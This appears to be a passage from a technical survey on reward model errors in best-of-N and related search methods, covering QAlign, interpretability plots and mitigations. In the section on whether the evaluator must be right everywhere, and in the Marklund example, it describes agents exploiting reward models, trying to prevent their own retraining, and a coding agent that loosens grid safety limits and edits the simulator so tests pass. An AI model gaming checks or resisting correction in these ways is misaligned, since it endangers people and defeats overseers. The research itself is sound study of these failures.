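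To reduce the bias, Agrawal and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial solution. They also used steps from later in a solution as examples of wrong steps at an earlier point. The false positive rate on PRMBench fell from 69% to 47%, while wrong rejections rose from 4% to 13%. Accuracy improved by up to 33% in best-of-N and up to 22% in guided search. Using the new model as the reward in reinforcement learning raised a small language model's score on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5%, but its score on olympiad problems dropped from 5.0% to 4.0%.

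### QAlign: sampling from the tilt

Beam search can't recover a partial response it has deleted, but other methods can erase part of a response and try again. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, under its model of verifier errors, a suitable form of backtracking can stop those errors from building up during generation. The method uses a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before. QAlign, from *Sample, Don't Search*, also uses a Markov chain, but with finished responses and an ordinary reward model.

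QAlign starts with a response from the base model and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current response.
2. Keep the text before that position and have the base model write a new ending.
3. Replace the current response with the new one with probability min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × L_old/L_new}. Otherwise, keep the current one.

Here r is the proxy reward and L is the length in tokens. If the new response is equally long and scores higher, the program always accepts it. If it scores 0.5 lower and β is 0.5, the program accepts it 37% of the time.

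Over many steps, the responses in the chain follow the exponential tilt with this β. The acceptance rule doesn't include the base model's probabilities because the base model writes the new endings, so likely responses already come up more often. QAlign can therefore work with a language model that returns only text. The length ratio corrects for longer responses having more positions to choose from.

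The final answer is the one that appears most often in the chain. For open-ended tasks, it is the response that shares the most wording with the others.

Under rough assumptions about normally distributed rewards, best-of-N resembles a tilt whose β shrinks as N grows. By the formula in *Sample, Don't Search*, this β is about 0.42 standard deviations of the reward at N = 100 and 0.27 at N = 10,000. In QAlign, β stays fixed, so more steps only bring the chain closer to the same target distribution.

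The table compares the methods using an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 language model and a general-purpose reward model. Each method used 1,024 responses per prompt. Weighted voting gives more weight to answers with higher proxy rewards. IFEval tests whether responses follow detailed instructions. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
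| MATH-500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 |

QAlign had the best result on all five tests, beating best-of-N by 13.6 points on average. Most of that lead probably comes from voting, because plain majority voting, which ignores the reward model, beat best-of-N by 8.8 points. QAlign's 4.8-point lead over majority voting is a better measure of what the reward model contributed.

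In another experiment, the researchers trained a reward model specifically for maths problems and generated up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-N was more accurate than QAlign at first, but its accuracy then began to fall while QAlign kept improving. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant information. QAlign needed a lot of computation on that benchmark just to match majority voting.

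Sampling from the tilted distribution doesn't remove the reward model's errors. In the maths example with β = 0.1, most responses in that distribution are good, so a vote would return the correct answer. With β = 0.04, most are polished but wrong. If these wrong responses all gave the same answer, a longer chain would make the vote more likely to return it.

QAlign therefore avoids the decline seen in best-of-N only if β is large enough to account for the reward model's errors. The researchers chose β so that QAlign would accept about half of the new responses on a sample of GSM8K training problems. This keeps the chain moving to new responses, but it doesn't test whether the reward model's scores are accurate enough to be given that much weight.

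### Does the evaluator have to be right everywhere?

A more general worry is that a strong enough search for high scores will find whatever the evaluator overrates, so the evaluator has to be right about every option. The argument consists of three claims: some bad options outscore all the good ones, the search can find these options, and it will choose them because of their scores.

Image classifiers show how this can happen. When a program adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that the image shows a dog, the result is often a strange pattern of dog-like fragments.

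Reward model exploits are most worrying in agents that plan. Developers can respond to an exploit by collecting human judgements on the new behaviour and retraining the reward model, which works well if people notice the exploit before it does serious harm. But an agent that can predict the results of its actions could find a harmful plan without trying it, and people might notice only once the plan was under way. The agent might also foresee the retraining and try to prevent it, since retraining would lower the plan's score.

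The problem may have an easy fix. Reward models could become robust as they get more capable, or their highest-scoring options could be close enough to the best ones. Developers could also penalise unfamiliar options, since recognising that an option is unusual is easier than judging how good it is. They could train several reward models and use only the lowest score for each option, or keep the agent close to actions that people would take.

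Each of these fixes has a weakness. Robustness near the training data isn't enough when a search can move far from that data. A penalty on unfamiliar options gives the agent a reason to look for bad options that the detector misses, and it also discourages good new ideas. Several reward models can share the same error, as the T5 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues showed. Keeping an agent close to human behaviour is safer, but it limits how far the agent can exceed human ability. A fix may still be possible, but it would have to hold up against a search for its weaknesses.

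Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to build agents that aim for high evaluations, because a plan that fools the evaluator serves such an agent as well as a plan that works. A student who cares only about marks similarly has a reason to look for ways to fool the examiner. These researchers would rather train agents to care about the result itself. Such an agent could still compare a few plans and choose the one that looks best, and it could misjudge a plan, but it wouldn't look for plans that it would misjudge.

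On this view, a capable agent need not choose whatever scores highest among all possible plans. But developers cannot reliably tell which of the two motives training has produced. An agent may also have to optimise a learned estimate of success when it has no human examples to imitate and no safe way to learn by trial and error.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues give the worry a mathematical form. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy reward based on outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold s. To avoid this, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

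Bits of information ≥ (1/a) × D(s ‖ u)

Here a is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, where the average is over possible environments. The number u is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward function. D(s ‖ u) is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin tosses with chances s and u of heads.

The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The proxy must therefore rank many outcomes well, not just identify one safe outcome that the agent may be unable to reach.

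If s is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. With a at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but not impossible number. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest specifying a single outcome could take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a safe objective is achievable.

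Like the data limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent. Real reward models generalise, so this assumption probably makes the problem look harder than it is.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Since protective shutdowns cause most outages, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Developers could correct the reward once they noticed this, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They suggest letting the agent keep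 learning people's preferences while it acts, which would drop the theorem's assumption of a fixed proxy.

### Likely responses and exact checks

One reply to the general argument is that a limited search never encounters most of the evaluator's errors. For example, the highest-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling was so improbable under Llama that no best-of-N search would ever return it.

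*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) makes a similar point about AI systems that help train or check other systems. A main system is more likely to exploit a helper if its training rewards it for the helper's output, and less likely if it pursues a largely independent goal. In some designs, developers may be able to control the optimisation so that it avoids inputs that would fool the helper.

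If a search cannot find the responses that a reward model overrates, the model needs to be accurate only on the responses that the search is likely to reach. Some reward models fail even this much weaker requirement. On the MBPP+ programming tasks, several favoured wrong programs in searches with at most 32 samples. A longer search also reaches rarer responses, and reinforcement learning can make rare responses common.

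Marklund and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they found that a suitably limited agent can do well even with a poorly informed proxy. In their proof, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to policies that use no information about the environment or the true reward. A language model is a better starting point for a search, because it has learned a lot from human text about what people want. The disagreement is mainly about more powerful agents. Developers want them to find solutions that people wouldn't think of, and a tight limit on unusual responses would rule out many of those.

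Another reply is that some tasks allow exact scoring, so the evaluator doesn't overrate any answer. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so once a search has found one, further samples can't make the result worse. Yu and colleagues note that on such tasks, accuracy equals the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Repeated sampling then needs no learned verifier to choose the final answer, though a learned verifier can still misdirect a beam search before it reaches one.

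Exact checks cover only what people have specified. A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement expresses the question someone meant to ask, and a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. The checker must also be out of the agent's reach, unlike the simulator in the electricity grid example.

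## Plotting and inspecting reward landscapes

A reward landscape represents the proxy reward of every possible response as a height, with reward peaks as its hills. Researchers have plotted the full landscape for single-token answers. There are far too many possible responses of ordinary length to score them all, so for these researchers plot samples from the base model or examine the reward model's internal states.

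### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, all built on versions of Gemma 2 or Llama 3. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. Sorting the tokens by score gives a complete ranking with no sampling error. The table gives examples from the top and bottom of the rankings for two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data.

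| Reward model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | LOVE, felicity, sonder, Wonder, HOPE | words for rape, racist slurs, Hitler, murderers |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, LOVE, LIFE, CONNECTION, imagination | .assertFalse, homosexuals, jihadists, .startswith |

Both reward models ranked words for minority groups near the bottom, far below most other irrelevant answers. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear unusually often in unsafe or rejected training examples.

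To compare the scores with human opinion, the researchers had the ten reward models rank roughly 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things from Wikipedia. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.55), while a reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65% (0.29). Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another chose the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors are volunteers and may not represent the public, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

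Changing "greatest" to "best" barely affected the rankings. Asking for the worst thing ever didn't simply reverse them, because many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few evasive answers, such as "depends", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, this effect was still statistically significant in two of the ten reward models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

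Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, too many to score them all, so the researchers looked for longer answers with an automated search that swaps one token at a time. With GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" scored 4.6 alone and 9.0 between two Markdown bold markers. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people should choose the bold version about 99% of the time, which is hard to believe. A single-token ranking misses peaks like this, and the automated search isn't guaranteed to find the highest ones.

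The ranking also leaves out the base model's probabilities. The score of a code fragment hardly matters if no language model would give it as an answer. Christian and colleagues found "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" among the most likely answers from pretrained Gemma models, but none of these ranked near the top for the reward models.

### How the choice of base model affects the ranking

Gemma's "love" and Llama's "freedom" are part of a wider pattern. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ranked answers to 54 prompts with the same ten reward models. They used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma-based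 ones did. But even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities the underlying language models give these words, even before instruction training. To see where two language models differ most, they treated one as an exponential tilt of the other, which makes a token's reward, up to scale and a constant, the log-ratio ln( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) of its probabilities under the two models.

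Ranking tokens by this quantity puts many irrelevant ones at the top and bottom. A token with a probability of 10^−12 under one model and 10^−8 under the other has a log-ratio of 9.2, although neither model would ever produce it, while a token whose probability rises from 10% to 50% has a log-ratio of only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives about 5 × 10^−8 and 0.48 in these examples. In the weighted ranking from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" came first out of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a Markdown bold marker.

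Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on the two base models, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the resulting reward models narrowed only during about the first third of training. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even after that much training, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on either of the two base models. This helps explain why reward models that share a pretrained model also share errors, as the T5 experiments suggested.

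### Proxy reward against log-probability

A simple plot of full-length responses has the log-probability ln π_ref(y|x) on the horizontal axis and the proxy reward on the vertical axis. Peaks that only a long search would find appear at the top left, where responses are rare and score highly.

In the maths example, we can plot each kind of response as a single point, with the log of its total probability under π_ref on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Ordinary responses are at (−0.1, 0.4), good ones at (−2.3, 0.8) and polished but wrong ones at (−6.9, 1.0). Two kinds are equally likely under the exponential tilt when r + β ln π_ref is the same for both, so the line joining them has a slope of −β. The slope is −0.181 from ordinary to good responses and −0.0435 from good to polished but wrong ones. As β falls, good responses therefore become more likely than ordinary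 ones at 0.181, and polished but wrong responses become more likely than good ones at 0.0435. A fourth kind of response that was below these lines, between the existing points, would never be the most likely kind at any β.

The plot is harder to read when each point is an individual response, because a text's log-probability falls roughly in proportion to its length. A reward model that scores long responses too highly could then appear to favour rare ones. Grouping responses by their final answer largely avoids this, and each group's share of the samples estimates its total probability. The plot doesn't show which high scores are accurate unless someone grades the responses and colours the points by grade.

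### Score against rank

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how evenly a reward model spreads its scores. They sampled 100 responses to each of ten random prompts from a helpfulness dataset and plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. If the scores were evenly spread, the points for every prompt would lie on a straight diagonal line. For most prompts, the points were far from that line, and the distance varied from prompt to prompt.

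Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration, but the plot doesn't include the true reward, so a reward model could rank every response correctly and still produce a strongly curved line, or rank them all backwards and produce a straight one. The spread of scores makes no difference to best-of-N, but it does matter for the exponential tilt, because the same β has a much stronger effect on a prompt with widely spread scores than on one where the scores are close together.

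A rank among 100 samples is also only an estimate of the score quantile u. Balashankar and colleagues give a bound on the error. With K samples, the largest error over all possible responses is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2K) )

For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.136. Errors near the top of the ranking are usually much smaller, but 100 samples can't separate the highest scores, because a response at the 99.5th percentile and one at the 99.95th would usually both score above all 100.

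### The calibration curve and its last step

The calibration curve Q(u) plots the true reward instead of the score on the vertical axis, and it determines the average result of best-of-N at every N. In the maths example, it rises from 0.4 to 0.9 at u = 0.9 and drops to 0.1 at u = 0.999. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, the part after the drop would take up a tenth of a millimetre.

With only 100 samples, the plot would usually not show the drop. The chance that none of the 100 is polished but wrong is 0.999^100, or 90.5%. In most of the remaining cases there would be just one. If the plot grouped the responses into ten bins, that response would share the top bin with about nine good ones. The bin's average true reward would be 0.82, so the curve would still seem to rise all the way to the top.

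If many prompts have the same problem, averaging the true reward at each rank across prompts can reveal it. With 100 samples per prompt, the highest-scoring response would have an average true reward of 0.82 and the second highest 0.90. A few hundred prompts would be enough to make this dip clear.

Finding the problem for a single prompt takes thousands of samples, but people need to grade only the highest-scoring ones. Among 10,000 responses, about ten would be polished but wrong, and grading the top 20 would almost always find them. Plotting −log₁₀(1 − u) instead of u also helps, because it spaces the starting points of the top 10%, top 1% and top 0.1% equally. The steps in the maths example would then be at 1 and 3, and the drop would be easy to see.

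### Survival plots for correct and wrong answers

A survival plot shows how quickly high scores become rare. The horizontal axis is a score s, and the vertical axis is the share of responses that score above s, on a logarithmic scale. An exponential tail appears as a straight line, a normal tail bends downwards, and a tail heavier than exponential flattens out. The shape of the tail doesn't show whether the highest-scoring responses are good, so separate curves for correct and wrong answers are more useful. If both curves are plotted as shares of all responses, dividing the correct curve by the wrong curve at s gives the odds that a response scoring above s is correct.

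In the earlier example, correct and incorrect responses are equally common, with average scores of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, respectively. About 16% of correct responses score above 2, compared with 8% of incorrect ones. The curves cross at 3.5, where 0.6% of each kind score higher. Above 5, incorrect responses outnumber correct ones by more than five to one. On average, a pool of 100 responses would contain fewer than one that scores above 3.5.

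The right-hand end of a survival plot always depends on only a few responses. Where four remain, the estimated share is typically wrong by about half. Combining prompts gives more data, but raw scores may not be comparable between prompts, so a single prompt with high scores could make up the whole tail. Subtracting each prompt's average score corrects for this, though not for differences in spread.

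### Hidden states in two dimensions

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimised responses in a compressed version of a reward model's hidden state. In their reward model, a layer called an information bottleneck turns the hidden state into a compact, noisy code, and a small network calculates the score from that code. Training penalises the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal distribution, which is meant to make the code keep only what helps predict people's preferences.

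The researchers used t-SNE to plot the codes of responses that a language model wrote before and after RLHF. This method arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, but the axes have no meaning and the distances between clusters can be misleading. GPT-4 labelled responses as overoptimised if they were, for example, excessively cautious, repetitive or unrelated to what the user wanted. Most of these were far from the main group of pre-RLHF responses.

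Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found the same pattern with four language models and 15 datasets. They also measured distances in the original code instead of on the plot. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a point is from the average, allowing for correlations. A shift of 5 counts as 5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 0.5 where it is 10. By this measure, responses labelled as overoptimised were much farther from the average than other responses from the same language model.

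This isn't a general way to inspect reward models, because both papers report that the pattern is weak or absent in reward models without the bottleneck. GPT-4 was also used to detect fairly obvious failures. A polished but wrong solution might have almost the same code in the bottleneck as a good one, and a response better than anything the language model wrote before could look like an outlier. The method is even less suited to best-of-N, which returns only responses that the base model wrote, so its mistakes come from the same distribution that defines what counts as normal.

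### Features inside a preference model

A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into parts that people may be able to interpret. It learns to rebuild each state as a sum of a few out of many thousands of directions, called features. In the 2024 blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs examined a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters, based on GPT-J, an early open language model. The autoencoders covered six layers and found about 32,000 features in each.

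Riggs chose the 2,000 pairs of responses with the largest score differences and used a fast approximation to find the 300 features that most affected the scores. Riggs then removed these features one at a time and measured the change. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Features for web addresses and repeated text also lowered scores. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

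Removing the features usually explained only part of the score differences. Features for film titles and famous names appeared to matter, but Riggs couldn't use them to change scores by editing the text.

A reader found a likely cause of the low scores for web addresses by counting them in the training data. When only one response in a pair contained "https://", it was the rejected one in 940 of 1,139 cases. The preference model had learned a rule that was right for about 83% of these pairs but had little to do with quality. Another reader asked whether autoencoders were necessary, since people can find such rules by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. Riggs hadn't compared the two approaches, but replied that features can show when an edit accidentally changes something else that affects the score, such as punctuation.

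### Following the score through the layers

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for examining newer reward models. A typical reward model calculates its score from the final hidden state h as

r = w · h + b

where w is a fixed list of weights, called the reward direction, and b is a constant. The library applies this formula to the hidden state after every layer. The resulting plot has the layer on the horizontal axis and the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses on the vertical axis.

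Nadaf tested two reward models with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses from RewardBench. In a Skywork model, the gap between the two responses' scores reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, whether the pairs concerned helpfulness, safety or correctness. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores, the gap reached half its final size between 64% and 78% of the way through. A late rise doesn't prove that the preference forms late, because earlier layers may represent the same information in a different direction.

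Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the library can also divide the final score into contributions from 64 components. The largest contributions came mostly from the last few layers. To test whether these components caused the preference, Nadaf swapped one component's activity at a time between the preferred and rejected responses. In a Skywork pair about helpfulness, a component in the last layer contributed the most, 5.6 points, but swapping it barely changed the score. Swapping the corresponding component in the first layer, which had contributed little, changed the score by 30 points.

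The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Each average covers only three pairs, so the exact values mean little, but they show that a large contribution is poor evidence of a large effect.

The library also computes directions meant to represent concepts, by comparing the hidden states of contrasting texts. In Skywork, adding one unit of the confidence direction raised the score by 0.77, and adding one unit of the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so both directions probably captured something else the example texts had in common. The library includes sparse autoencoders too, but Nadaf had not yet used them to break down these reward models' scores.

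### Why a smooth surface can mislead

Plotting software can turn a two-dimensional map of responses into a smooth surface by filling in heights between the points, but some of that surface may not correspond to any text. If a response on the left of the map scores 0.4 and one on the right scores 0.8, the surface might have a height of 0.6 halfway between them. But text consists of whole tokens, and there may be no sequence of tokens whose hidden state falls in that part of the map, in which case a search can't climb the slope shown there.

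Reducing thousands of dimensions to two also puts very different responses in the same place on the map. If one of them scores far higher than its neighbours, smoothing can hide that peak by averaging it with their scores.

Hills on a smoothed map of final hidden states can also be misleading. In a reward model r = w · h + b, where h is the final hidden state, the score rises steadily along the reward direction w and has no hills in the full space of hidden states, so any hills on the map come from the projection and the smoothing. The scores a search can reach depend on where real texts lie in that space, which a filled-in surface doesn't show. It's safer to plot only the points and colour them by score.

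*Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses t-SNE to map a language model's reasoning steps by their distance from each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. The map helps distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, but it doesn't show a reward model's scores.

### Which plot answers which question

| Question | Most useful plot | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
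| Which very short answers get extreme scores? | Ranking of every token | Whether the base model would ever give these answers |
| At what β does a rare kind of response take over? | Proxy reward against log-probability, with responses grouped by kind | Whether the high scores are deserved |
| Will the same β have a similar effect on every prompt? | Score against rank for each prompt | Whether the ranking is correct |
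| When will more samples make best-of-N worse? | Calibration curve, with the top of the ranking spread out | Whether there are well over N samples |
| Are the highest-scoring responses mostly correct? | Survival curves for correct and wrong answers | How many responses remain at the right-hand end |
| Has RLHF produced unusual responses? | Distances in the code of a reward model with a bottleneck | Whether the unusual responses are actually worse |
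| What in a text raises or lowers its score? | Effects of removing sparse autoencoder features | Whether editing the text has the same effect |
| Which parts of the reward model affect the score? | Effects of swapping components between responses | Whether the result holds for many pairs |

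## Ways to limit the damage from reward errors

Developers with enough graded responses to plot a calibration curve can use the same grades to choose the size of the search. Without grades, they can make the search less greedy or retrain the reward model on the kinds of response it scores too highly. Most of these methods still have a setting that is hard to choose without knowing the true reward.

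### Capping the number of samples

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples (a smaller N). Gui and colleagues tested this on PPE, with 32 graded responses per prompt. They checked whether the highest-scoring responses to half of the prompts were worse than average. If so, they capped N at the value with the highest accuracy on that half and measured the gain on the other half. Otherwise they left N at 32.

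On the six programming combinations where the highest-scoring responses were worse than average, the cap raised accuracy by 9.24 percentage points compared with best-of-32. The average gain over all 65 combinations was only 0.85 points because few needed a cap. A softer rule that doesn't always return the top-ranked response gained 9.16 points on the same six, so the cap's main advantage over that rule is that it saves computation.

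A cap can't protect against errors that are too rare to show up in the graded responses. In the maths example, the test would leave N at 32, which is close to the best value, but that wouldn't make a search with 1,000 samples safe.

### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best N instead of trying each value. It needs both the proxy and the true reward for a set of responses, though only once. The true rewards can come from a stronger scorer that is too slow for everyday use. The program converts the proxy rewards to score quantiles, estimates the calibration curve Q(u) and solves

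∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with N, treating N as continuous. In the maths example, the solution is 40.1, which rounds to the best N of 40.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once, but this isn't always true. Because the equation holds at every turning point, including the bottom of a dip, HedgeTune can select a minor peak or even the worst N in the range. It also needs a lot of data to find rare errors. In their tests with trained reward models, Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 scored responses for each of 800 prompts.

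The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples for each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The number is 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Averaging the best-of-N density over this random number gives the winner's score quantile the density

(1 + μu) × e^(μ(u−1))

This is almost the same as an exponential tilt applied to score quantiles. When both have the same average quantile, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. Developers can therefore approximate tilts of any strength by changing μ, without training a new language model for each one.

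HedgeTune can also choose μ, but Best-of-Poisson doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In the maths example, Best-of-Poisson's average true reward peaks at 0.860, at an average of about 42 samples per prompt, and then declines. Best-of-40 reaches 0.861.

### Stopping early without grades

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only proxy rewards. As samples for a prompt come in, a program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores. It treats the group with the higher average as correct responses and the other group as incorrect ones. It then uses the two groups' means and standard deviations to calculate n*, the number of samples at which incorrect responses should catch up.

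The search stops once it has drawn n* samples, but only if the lower-scoring group has the wider spread. It always draws at least 32 samples because the formula is unreliable for small searches. When it stops, it returns the highest-scoring response it has drawn.

The researchers tested the rule with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model whose results often got worse in large searches. On the problems where this happened, stopping early gave higher accuracy than drawing every planned sample and used far fewer samples. On problems where accuracy kept rising, stopping early didn't improve it.

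The rule fails when the two groups don't correspond to correct and incorrect responses. Even if every response to a prompt is wrong, the mixture still has a higher-scoring group, and the program would count the polished but wrong responses in it as correct. The rule can also stop the search too late. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, accuracy peaks at seven samples, but the search would draw at least 32.

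### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β), instead of always returning the top-scoring one. A very small β makes it effectively the same as best-of-N, and a very large β makes all N responses about equally likely to be picked.

Khalaf and colleagues used HedgeTune to choose β in their artificial test with a single summarisation prompt. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, the tuned rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with about 50 or more samples. In tests with trained reward models, it reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline. When a reward model made the results worse from the start, the best setting ignored it.

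The benefit was smaller in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate robot actions and described it as a modest mitigation. No single value of β was best on both performance measures for every type of scoring error.

When N is large, soft best-of-N is close to an exponential tilt, which reached an average true reward of at most 0.794 in the maths example.

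### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues replace the exponential with a straight line. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives no weight to responses that score below a threshold t. Above it, the weight grows in proportion to the distance from t:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max{0, (r(x, y) − t)/β}

The threshold follows from β, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The algorithm has three steps:

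1. Draw N responses from the base model, score them, and find the t at which their average weight is 1.
2. Go through base-model responses one at a time. Accept each with probability (r − t)/(R − t), where R is the highest possible reward, and reject any that score below t.
3. Return the first accepted response. If all N are rejected, return one more draw from the base model.

Take the maths example with β = 0.04, and suppose t is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that ordinary responses get no weight. The probabilities add up to 1 if

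(0.099 × (0.8 − t) + 0.001 × (1 − t)) / 0.04 = 1

This gives t = 0.402. The algorithm multiplies the probability of good responses by 0.398/0.04, or 9.95, and that of polished but wrong ones by 0.598/0.04, or 14.95. Good responses end up with 98.5% of the probability and polished but wrong ones with 1.5%, so the average true reward is 0.888.

An exponential tilt with the same β favours polished but wrong responses over good ones by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, compared with 1.5 here. The sampling also takes little compute. Step 2 accepts two thirds of the good responses and all the polished but wrong ones, so accepting a response takes about 15 draws on average. With N = 100, the chance of rejecting every response is about 0.1%.

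The table shows how the result depends on β.

| β | Threshold t | Ordinary | Good | Polished but wrong | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.340 | 53.8% | 45.5% | 0.7% | 0.626 |
| 0.04 | 0.402 | 0% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.888 |
| 0.01 | 0.702 | 0% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.876 |
| 0.001 | 0.792 | 0% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0.734 |
| 0.0002 | 0.800 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.100 |

The algorithm does better than best-of-N with the optimal N for any β between about 0.005 and 0.043. If β is too small, the algorithm is as vulnerable to reward errors as best-of-N with a very large N.

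This ordering of the methods is specific to the example. If the reward model gave good responses a score of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the ranking of responses would stay the same, so best-of-40 would still reach 0.861. But good responses would score only slightly above ordinary ones and far below polished but wrong ones, so InferenceTimePessimism would reach at most 0.854.

### Why the weights are linear

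The linear weights maximise the average proxy reward minus β times half the chi-squared divergence from the base model. Write C_π for the coverage coefficient of the new distribution, which is the chi-squared divergence plus one, and ε² for the reward model's mean squared error under the base model. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average size of the error under π ≤ √(C_π × ε²)

Penalizing chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes the largest average error that the search could encounter. KL divergence does not bound this error.

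From this, Huang and colleagues derive a guarantee. If C is the coverage coefficient of a better policy π* and N is at least about R/β, ignoring logarithms, then up to constant factors

Regret ≤ √(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

The term β × C is the loss from too much caution, and ε²/β is the loss from too little. Neither grows with N, so extra samples can't push the result below this guaranteed level. Setting β to √(ε²/C) makes the bound proportional to √(C × ε²), which matches, up to a constant, the limit for every possible search. In the maths example, this β is about 0.013 and gives an average true reward of 0.880.

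Nobody knows C or ε² for a new prompt, so developers have to tune β on graded examples. Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice and cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Task and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
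|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
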